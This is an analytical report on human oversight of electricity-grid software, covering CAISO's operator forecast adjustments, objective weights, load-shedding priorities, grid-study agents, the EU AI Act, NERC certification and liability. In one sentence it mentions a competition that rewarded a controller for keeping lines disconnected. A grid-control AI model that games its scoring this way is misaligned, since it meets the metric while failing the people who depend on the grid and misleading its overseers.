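Some safety margins cover the worst single failure. CAISO uses one of these to limit its area's exports in the day-ahead market, according to the July edition of its *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026). Other margins cover a chosen share of forecast errors. A margin at the 97.5th percentile is too small about one time in 40, and one at the 75th is too small one time in four. When CAISO committed power stations for the next day, it used the 97.5th percentile on 4 percent of days, used lower percentiles on 44 percent, and made no adjustment on the other 52 percent, according to its independent market monitor's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026). The monitor therefore thinks that designing a new reserve to always cover the 97.5th percentile could mean buying much more than necessary in most hours.

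Weak tests can leave an error undetected for years. From March 2021 to September 2025, CAISO's five-minute market software wrongly classified some congested lines as places with too little competition, and may have lowered some sellers' offers unnecessarily. CAISO considers the effect limited. When it launched a larger day-ahead market in May 2026, staff took extra time to check the results, and met the 1 p.m. publication deadline on only 61 percent of days that month. Despite these checks, an incorrect setting remained until 3 July. It limited reserves by how much a unit could change its output in 60 minutes, rather than the intended 30.

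### Choosing between two actions

Suppose a line is about to overload and the software can relieve it in two ways:

| Action | Extra cost | Renewable energy wasted |
|---|---|---|
| A: turn down a wind farm | €4,000 | 60 MWh |
| B: pay a battery to charge, and turn down the wind farm slightly | €7,000 | 10 MWh |

The software picks the action with the lower total:

total = extra cost + *w* × energy wasted

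The weight *w* is how many euros it is worth paying to avoid wasting one megawatt-hour. A's total is 4,000 + 60*w* and B's is 7,000 + 10*w*. They are equal when 50*w* = 3,000, so A has the lower total when *w* is below €60 and B has the lower total when it is above €60. At a weight of €40, A's total is €6,400 and B's is €7,400. At €80, A's total is €8,800 and B's is €7,800.

The right choice can also change while the weight stays the same. If B actually costs €8,500, A and B have equal totals at a weight of €90. A is therefore better at a weight of €80, but software using the old cost estimate will choose B. If a crew is working on the battery's connection, B is impossible at any weight.

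These three facts call for different kinds of authority. The weight determines how much customers pay for cleaner electricity, so the public should decide it, through regulators and elected governments. A company's managers can reasonably set goals that mainly affect the company, such as limiting wear on its switches. Engineers should decide how to model costs and power flows, because they can test a model against measurements. They should also fit the model to the local network, as Southern Company did with its 20 feeder templates, and check that the scoring rewards good control, since one competition rewarded a controller for keeping lines disconnected. Operators know what is happening today, so they should be able to block an action that the model wrongly treats as possible.

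An operator with 20 years' experience is therefore the right person to report on the crew and probably a useful adviser on the model, but has no special right to decide what customers should pay for wind power. In practice, this division of responsibility is less clear, because regulators cannot foresee every trade-off and engineers may have to choose a weight that nobody outside the company has discussed.

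### How California's operators correct their market software

CAISO's market software is an optimiser that schedules power stations, batteries and imports an hour ahead, then every 15 minutes, then every five. At each stage, operators can change the demand forecast that the optimiser receives. CAISO calls this load conformance, also known as load bias.

Between 6 and 7 p.m. in 2025, operators added an average of about 1,400 megawatts, or 3 percent of the year's highest demand, to the 15-minute forecast. They added only 430 megawatts to the five-minute forecast. The software therefore arranged roughly 970 megawatts more supply in the earlier stage than the later one required, and operators could use the difference if demand rose or solar power faded faster than expected.

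According to CAISO's market monitor, operators make these adjustments to secure spare capacity that can raise its output quickly and to correct for errors in the model, including those caused by power stations not following their instructions. The largest daytime adjustments of 2025, of 2,500 megawatts or more, mostly came on 14 and 15 March, when solar output was unusually low. Most of the extreme evening adjustments came during a record heat wave in late May. Operators were evidently responding to conditions on those days, but the high average suggests that they also added a large margin on ordinary evenings.

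The argument for the practice is that the software's own reserve is inadequate. CAISO introduced the flexible ramping product in 2016 to provide this reserve, but its horizon is only 5 to 15 minutes. In 2025, its upward price for areas that had passed a check of their supplies was above zero in only about 0.4 percent of 15-minute intervals, so it rarely changed the optimiser's decisions. Some power stations take much longer than 15 minutes to start, so an operator who waits for the software to detect a shortage may have no option left except load shedding.

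The critics object mainly to the adjustments' effect on prices. During the evening peak, the adjustments contributed to higher prices in the 15-minute market than in the five-minute market. They also hide the cost of the extra security, because the price reflects demand that nobody forecast. The monitor would rather have CAISO buy an explicit reserve with a horizon of one to four hours. It calls CAISO's area an outlier among the western areas that share the real-time market because of the size and frequency of its 15-minute adjustments.

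In a shared market, a California operator who adds 1,400 megawatts to a forecast for safety can affect prices for buyers in other states. Supporters of a rival market argue that CAISO has conflicting duties because it runs the western market while keeping the power supply reliable in its own part of it, according to RTO Insider's *load conformance*. They have an interest in saying so, and operators in other areas can adjust their own forecasts too. The California operators' authority comes from CAISO's board, which approved rules that let them allow for errors in renewable energy forecasts, as RTO Insider's *CAISO Board Approves Forecast Error Measures* reports.

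### What happened when operators adjusted less

In late December 2025, CAISO began a pilot to deal with the causes of the real-time adjustments. The average adjustment during peak hours fell to about 50 megawatts in January and February 2026, from 1,400 in the same months of 2025, according to the April edition of CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026). Operators made adjustments 1.3 percent of the time in January and 0.5 percent in February. The 15-minute and five-minute schedules for trade between areas also matched more closely.

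CAISO states that reducing the adjustments lowers costs. That is plausible, but the fall in prices that winter is poor evidence for it. Hildebrandt, who heads CAISO's market monitor, reports in *Department of Market Monitoring update* (2026) that prices across the western market were 35 percent lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, mainly because gas was cheaper.

The pilot ran in a fairly quiet winter and ended in early March, so it did not test the hot evenings when a shortage is most dangerous. CAISO also had more controllable capacity ready in most five-minute intervals than in the previous winter, partly because of batteries. The earlier adjustments may have been too large, or new batteries may have made them unnecessary. CAISO cut the adjustments by 96 percent in the pilot without a longer-range reserve, which casts some doubt on the monitor's view, published in June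 2026, that this kind of reserve appears to be the only viable way to reduce the need for such large adjustments.

In the day-ahead market, operators can also raise the demand forecast to make sure that enough power stations will be available the next day. On 1 May 2026, CAISO began buying a new reserve intended to cover much of the same uncertainty. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Department of Market Monitoring report*, found that the average adjustment in July was 125 megawatts, compared with 835 in July 2025. Operators made no adjustments in May and made them on only two days in June. The reserve cost about $10.6 million in its first three months across the three areas that take part.

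The new reserve may not be the only reason operators made fewer adjustments. Day-ahead adjustments had already been minimal between October 2025 and January 2026, and CAISO has also written down the conditions under which operators may use them. CAISO found that the reserve covered only a small part of actual forecast errors, and other power stations and batteries covered the rest. Still, the two falls together suggest that much of the operators' correcting made up for temporary gaps in CAISO's forecasts, rules and products.

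Another kind of correction has grown. Operators can bypass the market and order a power station to start or change its output, and these orders supplied 0.41 percent of the area's energy in 2025, up from 0.34 percent in 2024. In spring and summer, many of the start orders were for voltage support, a need that the day-ahead model does not directly include. Spain lacked voltage control on the day of its blackout, so it would be dangerous to remove the operators' power to give these orders before improving the model.

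### Which customers lose power first

Better models cannot settle every choice. Suppose a utility has to cut demand by 50 megawatts for an hour, and three districts each use 50 megawatts:

| District | Customers | Estimated economic loss if cut off for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial estate | 200 | €600,000 |
| Suburb | 20,000 | €200,000 |
| Blocks of flats | 30,000 | €100,000 |

If the objective is to cut off as few customers as possible, the software cuts power to the industrial estate. If the objective is to minimise economic loss, it cuts power to the flats. If the objective is to share the burden equally, it cuts power to each district for 20 minutes. Each answer is optimal for its objective, and neither a faster computer nor a more experienced operator would show which objective is fair.

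Some objectives contain an easily missed judgement about whose losses matter most. If analysts estimate economic loss from what people would pay to avoid a power cut, poor households will tend to lose power first because they can afford to pay less. Minimising the number of customers cut off treats a factory with 500 workers as equal to one flat. Giving every customer an equal turn without power harms some more than others, because a 20-minute cut may ruin a factory's production for the day, barely affect most homes, and endanger someone who depends on an electric breathing machine.

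Exemptions also shift the burden of outages onto other districts. If ten equal districts take turns being off, one at a time, during a four-hour shortage, each loses power for 24 minutes. If the utility exempts five of them because they contain hospitals or waterworks, the other five lose power for 48 minutes each. Homes that share a feeder with a hospital keep their power, even though their residents need it no more than anyone else.

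Cutting off gas facilities in Texas was a mistake by almost any standard, and engineers and operators can correct such mistakes with better lists of critical facilities. But better lists don't settle which households should wait longest for power. Large industrial customers in France and Italy have agreed in advance that they can be disconnected, but a utility can't sign such a contract with every home. Operators have no time for a public debate during an emergency, so regulators should approve the order of priority beforehand, and operators or relays can then carry it out.

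### Can software do the tuning?

Once people set a goal, software can already do some of the tuning. CAISO uses a statistical model to decide how much flexible supply each western area needs. People choose the share of forecast errors to cover, and the model estimates the necessary megawatts from past errors and current forecasts. In one application in 2025, the target was 95 percent and the model achieved between 88 and 92 percent, depending on the area. People at CAISO's market monitor traced part of the shortfall to how far ahead the forecasts were made. The model's designers had built it for forecasts made 45 to 55 minutes ahead, but CAISO was also applying it to forecasts made up to 102.5 minutes ahead.

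Language-model agents might take over more of the engineers' work. Picault and Goubet describe agents that carry out grid studies. A user asks in ordinary language what would happen if a certain line failed, and approves the agents' plan before they carry it out. The agents can use 34 tools, one of which saves the study as a program that an engineer can rerun to check it.

Such agents could help people choose settings by testing far more cases than a team has time for. RTE's ten-year plan combines 18 sets of assumptions about production and consumption, and an agent could test a proposed safety margin under each. But so far RTE has demonstrated only the analysis of component failures, and studies with its own staff were still being planned in 2026. The system also filters and condenses its results so that the language model can process them, so engineers choosing margins would need to make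 sure the summary still included near misses.

Picault and Goubet also want to give each user only the tools that suit their role, so that control-room staff could not alter the structure of the planners' network model. The same principle could apply to the agents. An agent could simulate many different weights but have no access to the one the live system uses.

Software could also try to learn the weights by watching operators. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals that would explain a person's choices. In the earlier example, an operator who chooses B over A appears to value a megawatt-hour of renewable energy at more than €60. Suppose the operator must later choose between paying €5,000 and wasting 40 megawatt-hours, or paying €8,000 and wasting 10. The two options have equal total costs at a weight of €100 per megawatt-hour, so choosing the cheaper action implies a weight below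 €100. Any weight between €60 and €100 explains both decisions, and observing more choices would narrow the range.

This inference assumes that the operator was thinking only about cost and waste. If the operator chose B because a crew was working near the wind farm, the software would mistake a safety decision for a preference for wind power. The software can also learn bad habits. A program trained on the choices of CAISO's operators in 2025 would have learned to add about 1,400 megawatts on a typical evening, even though 50 was enough in the pilot a few weeks later. Operators' choices also don't show what the public wants, even when the software interprets them correctly.

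Learning from operators' choices is still mostly a proposal for grids. *AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) includes inverse reinforcement learning in the AI4REALNET project's research plans, along with systems in which people and AI learn from each other. CORDIS lists two of the project's publications on inverse reinforcement learning, one on very large problems and one that uses the choices of less skilled experts to narrow down the possible goals. Both develop general methods and do not test them on grid operators. Another paper on the list applies reinforcement learning with several objectives to topology actions. Such methods can produce a range of solutions for people to choose from, much as GridOptions does with optimisation, so nobody has to fix a single weighting of the objectives in advance.

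Westerbeck and colleagues asked operators why they rejected plans. This approach has gone further in practice and avoids some of the guesswork, because an operator can explain, for example, that there was a crew on the line. The answers can improve the model and its limits, but they cannot establish how much customers would pay for cleaner electricity or which customers should lose power first.

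## Legal duties, certification and responsibility for failures

In Europe and North America, the people who run a transmission grid in real time must hold a certificate, but few rules require them to approve what the software does. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight from December 2027, but only for some of the AI used on grids.

### When AI on a grid counts as high-risk in the EU

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III, reprinted by SpringLex (2024), includes in this category AI "intended to be used as safety components" in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI system is therefore not high-risk simply because it is used on a grid.

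Under *Recital 55*, an explanatory passage in the Act, a safety component directly protects the infrastructure, or people and property, but the infrastructure can function without it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, revised the Act's general definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for purposes such as efficiency, automation or better performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

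The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples that accompany its draft guidelines:

| Supply | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns | Forecasting demand; forecasting imbalances under human supervision; warning a control room of possible outages |
| Water | Sensing pressure; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | (no example) |
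| Gas | (no example) | Predicting when pipelines need maintenance |
| Heating | (no example) | Patrolling a plant with robots that only detect problems |

The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the category as a "narrow gateway". The category is also hard to apply. The Commission excludes anomaly detection when an operator checks the anomalies, yet its example of a high-risk system also only supports people's decisions. It excludes imbalance forecasts because it sees no direct link between the forecast and the harm, though it accepts that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability. It excludes outage warnings partly because a false warning would not cause an outage. That reasoning does not account for missed warnings, which become more dangerous once operators rely on the tool.

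None of the electricity examples is software that switches lines or dispatches power stations by itself. Such a controller would probably be high-risk if its failure could cut power to a hospital. Its owner might argue that it is not a safety component under Recital 55 because the grid cannot function without it. That reading would exempt the software a grid depends on most, and it fits poorly with the new definition, which covers any component whose failure endangers people.

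The Act covers more than machine learning. Its new list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems includes expert systems and AI based on search and optimisation. An optimiser such as RTE's NAZA might be covered, although the existence of a code does not make every optimiser an AI system. A relay that only follows rules written by people falls outside the Act's definition of AI.

### What the EU will require of human overseers

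The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the amended text on human oversight. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias
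- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it in a safe state.

Article 14 requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only when AI is used for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. An electricity company could therefore comply by having a human on the loop, who supervises the AI without approving each action. The article's "stop" also has to mean stopping the AI without shutting down the grid, so relays, simpler automation or operators must be able to take over. A company that had removed these fallbacks would struggle to show that its AI could be stopped safely.

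Under the Act, an organisation that uses an AI system is its deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article's third paragraph leaves deployers free to organise their own staff for this. These provisions do not require the overseer to have worked in a control room, so a software engineer could qualify for some systems.

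These duties will not apply to grid safety components until 2 December 2027, because the Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026. Systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private utility that installs a controller in November 2027 could avoid duties that another utility would have if it installed the same product in January 2028. The first utility could lose this exemption by improving the software, but it is unclear whether regularly retraining a model on new data would count as a significant design change.

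Since February 2025, companies have had to take measures on their staff's AI literacy, even when their AI systems are not high-risk. The Omnibus weakened this duty. Companies must now support the development of that literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Certified operators

Older rules come closer to requiring skilled operators. A 2017 EU regulation on running transmission grids requires each system operator to train and certify its real-time staff. They may not work unsupervised in the control room without a certificate, which lasts up to five years. The system operator issues the certificates itself, so standards can differ between countries.

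In North America, the reliability body NERC certifies grid operators. Its standard PER-003 requires organisations that operate the transmission grid or balance supply to fill their real-time positions with NERC-certified operators. Another standard, PER-005, requires each organisation to list the real-time tasks that matter for reliability, train its operators in them and verify that each operator can do them. If a task changes, the organisation must verify this again within six months. An AI tool that changed how operators relieve congestion could therefore trigger new training and checks.

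These standards ensure that qualified people are present, but do not generally require them to approve automatic actions. NERC's standard PRC-006 requires programmes that shed load automatically when frequency falls too far. NERC's standards do not cover most local networks, where several US utilities let FLISR restore supply without an operator's approval.

A transmission company would therefore find it hard to justify an empty control room, however good its software. But it could let certified operators spend most of a shift watching automation. Certification will preserve their manual skills only if the training and tests include tasks that the software normally does.

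### Official advice on AI in industrial control

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) jointly with other agencies from the US and six allied countries. Operational technology means systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and deals mainly with machine learning, including language models and AI agents.

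The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop. They think language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because these models can invent plausible but false information. On a grid, this advice would rule out letting a language-model agent decide alone which customers to disconnect in an emergency. It would still allow an assistant that checks outage requests, as in California, provided that staff make the decisions.

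The guidance is less strict about other AI. Where AI changes the control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or independent sensors to decide when a person should intervene. An AI controller could then act alone under normal conditions and wait for approval when a reading is outside the safe range.

Much of the advice is about preparing for failure. Companies should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they switch. They should train staff to check its output against other sensors or their own senses. They should also compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. That comparison would have shown the main weakness of PNNL's classifier, its many false reports of generator trips.

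The agencies prefer arrangements in which the control network sends data out to the AI, and the AI has no permanent access back in. This would prevent an attacker who took over a forecasting tool from using it to open breakers, the way attackers in Ukraine used the operators' own software. But an AI system that controls breakers needs a way to send them commands, so a utility that wants autonomous control has to give up some of this protection.

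CISA and its partners also expect human involvement to improve safety, catch errors and keep people in practice. They give no measurements to support this. Their advice is a reasonable precaution for untested AI, but it is weak evidence that human approval improves results once a system has a good record.

### New York's inquiry

On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies within 60 days. The order opened an inquiry and contained no findings about any utility's performance, although Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls it an audit. The commission was concerned about risks including invented answers, wrong settings, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". It plans to judge the utilities' procedures against common frameworks for AI governance.

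Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems before they affect customers. The commission mentioned other uses in the state, such as predicting outages and analysing drone images of vegetation. None of these uses involves AI switching lines by itself.

The commission's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Read literally, it includes optimisers and perhaps FLISR. If utilities list only their machine learning tools, the commission could get a long inventory of chatbots and forecasting tools that omits software already acting on the grid.

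### Legal requirements and better results

Picault and Goubet write that power grids must comply with the AI Act and therefore need human oversight. This overstates the law, because the Act's high-risk duties cover only safety components. Their own agents carry out grid studies and would probably fall outside that category unless control-room staff used them for safety decisions.

Legislators may require a human operator for reasons other than reliability, such as giving people harmed by a decision someone to complain to, so the requirement does not show that operators make the grid more reliable. Those other reasons can justify some loss of performance, but legislators should know how large the loss is.

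An operator who checks an imbalance forecast might prevent a serious mistake, even though the Commission's draft examples leave such forecasts out of the high-risk category. Utilities therefore have to consider the law and the evidence separately. Where a utility can choose whether FLISR needs an operator's approval, measurements of outage time can help it decide. Transmission control rooms must have certified staff, so the evidence can only help decide what those staff should do.

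### Who should answer for a decision

Marot and colleagues wanted people to keep control partly to preserve accountability. When a grid fails, customers deserve an explanation, and someone has to correct the cause and perhaps pay for the damage. Software cannot pay compensation, and its explanation of its own reasoning may be wrong. A person or an organisation must therefore be able to answer for every important decision.

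The argument supports making a named person responsible for each automatic system, but that person could be an engineer who tested it months earlier. It doesn't show that an operator must approve each action. A utility can answer for a relay that acts alone, for example, because an engineer chose the setting and the utility can check whether the choice was sound.

The main objection to relying on human approval is that it can put the blame on someone who had no real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. NESO's operators were close to this position when a programming error led them to approve overpriced battery instructions.

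It is fair to hold an operator responsible for a bad decision only if they had the information to recognise it, the time to check it, the authority to refuse it and a better option. Article 26 covers authority but does not mention time. An operator who has 57 seconds to choose and connect reactors by hand, as happened in Spain, cannot oversee much, however well trained they are.

Supporters of approval can reply that companies are good at spreading blame. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal, Red Eléctrica and the large utilities blamed each other. Naming an operator at least shows who made the final decision. But naming the engineer who approved the software and the manager who decided how many operators would watch it would also make responsibility clear, and both had more time to think than the operator did.

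This works only if investigators can reconstruct what happened. CISA and its partners recommend logging AI decisions under an identity separate from those used by people and other machines. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs under their control for at least six months.

### An example of liability

Suppose an AI tool recommends a switching plan and an operator approves it. A line overloads, sags into a tree and starts a fire that causes €6 million of damage. The vendor's contract with the utility limits the vendor's liability to €1 million. The table gives a plausible outcome for each of four possible causes, though the law varies between countries.

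| Cause | Utility | Vendor | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The utility's engineers entered too high a limit for the line | Pays €6 million | Pays nothing | Not at fault, because the plan looked safe |
| The vendor knew about a dangerous bug and did not report it | Pays the victims and claims money back from the vendor | Pays €1 million, or more if a court sets the limit aside | Not at fault |
| The operator ignored a clear warning, with 20 minutes to check it | Pays €6 million as the employer | Pays nothing | May face retraining or discipline |
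| The utility gave the operator 15 seconds to check a complicated plan | Pays €6 million | May share the cost if it recommended this procedure | Should not take the blame |

The utility usually pays first for a failure because it runs the grid and employs the operator. NERC fines organisations, not individual operators, for breaking its standards. This gives utilities a reason to prevent mistakes, but a manager may still find it convenient to blame the person who clicked "approve".

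In the EU, some victims will also be able to claim directly from the vendor. New product liability rules treat software as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026. A family whose house burned down would have to show that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that the vendor was careless. The €1 million limit would not apply to their claim. A factory could not use these rules to recover lost production.

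A utility can also take on the vendor's duties under the AI Act. If it buys a forecasting tool and turns it into a high-risk controller, it becomes the provider of that system. Under the European Union's amendments, the original vendor must then supply technical documents, disclose known ways the tool can fail and give access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it clearly stated that the tool must not be turned into a high-risk system. Before buying a tool, a utility should therefore settle what it may use the tool for, who must report faults and who can switch the AI off.
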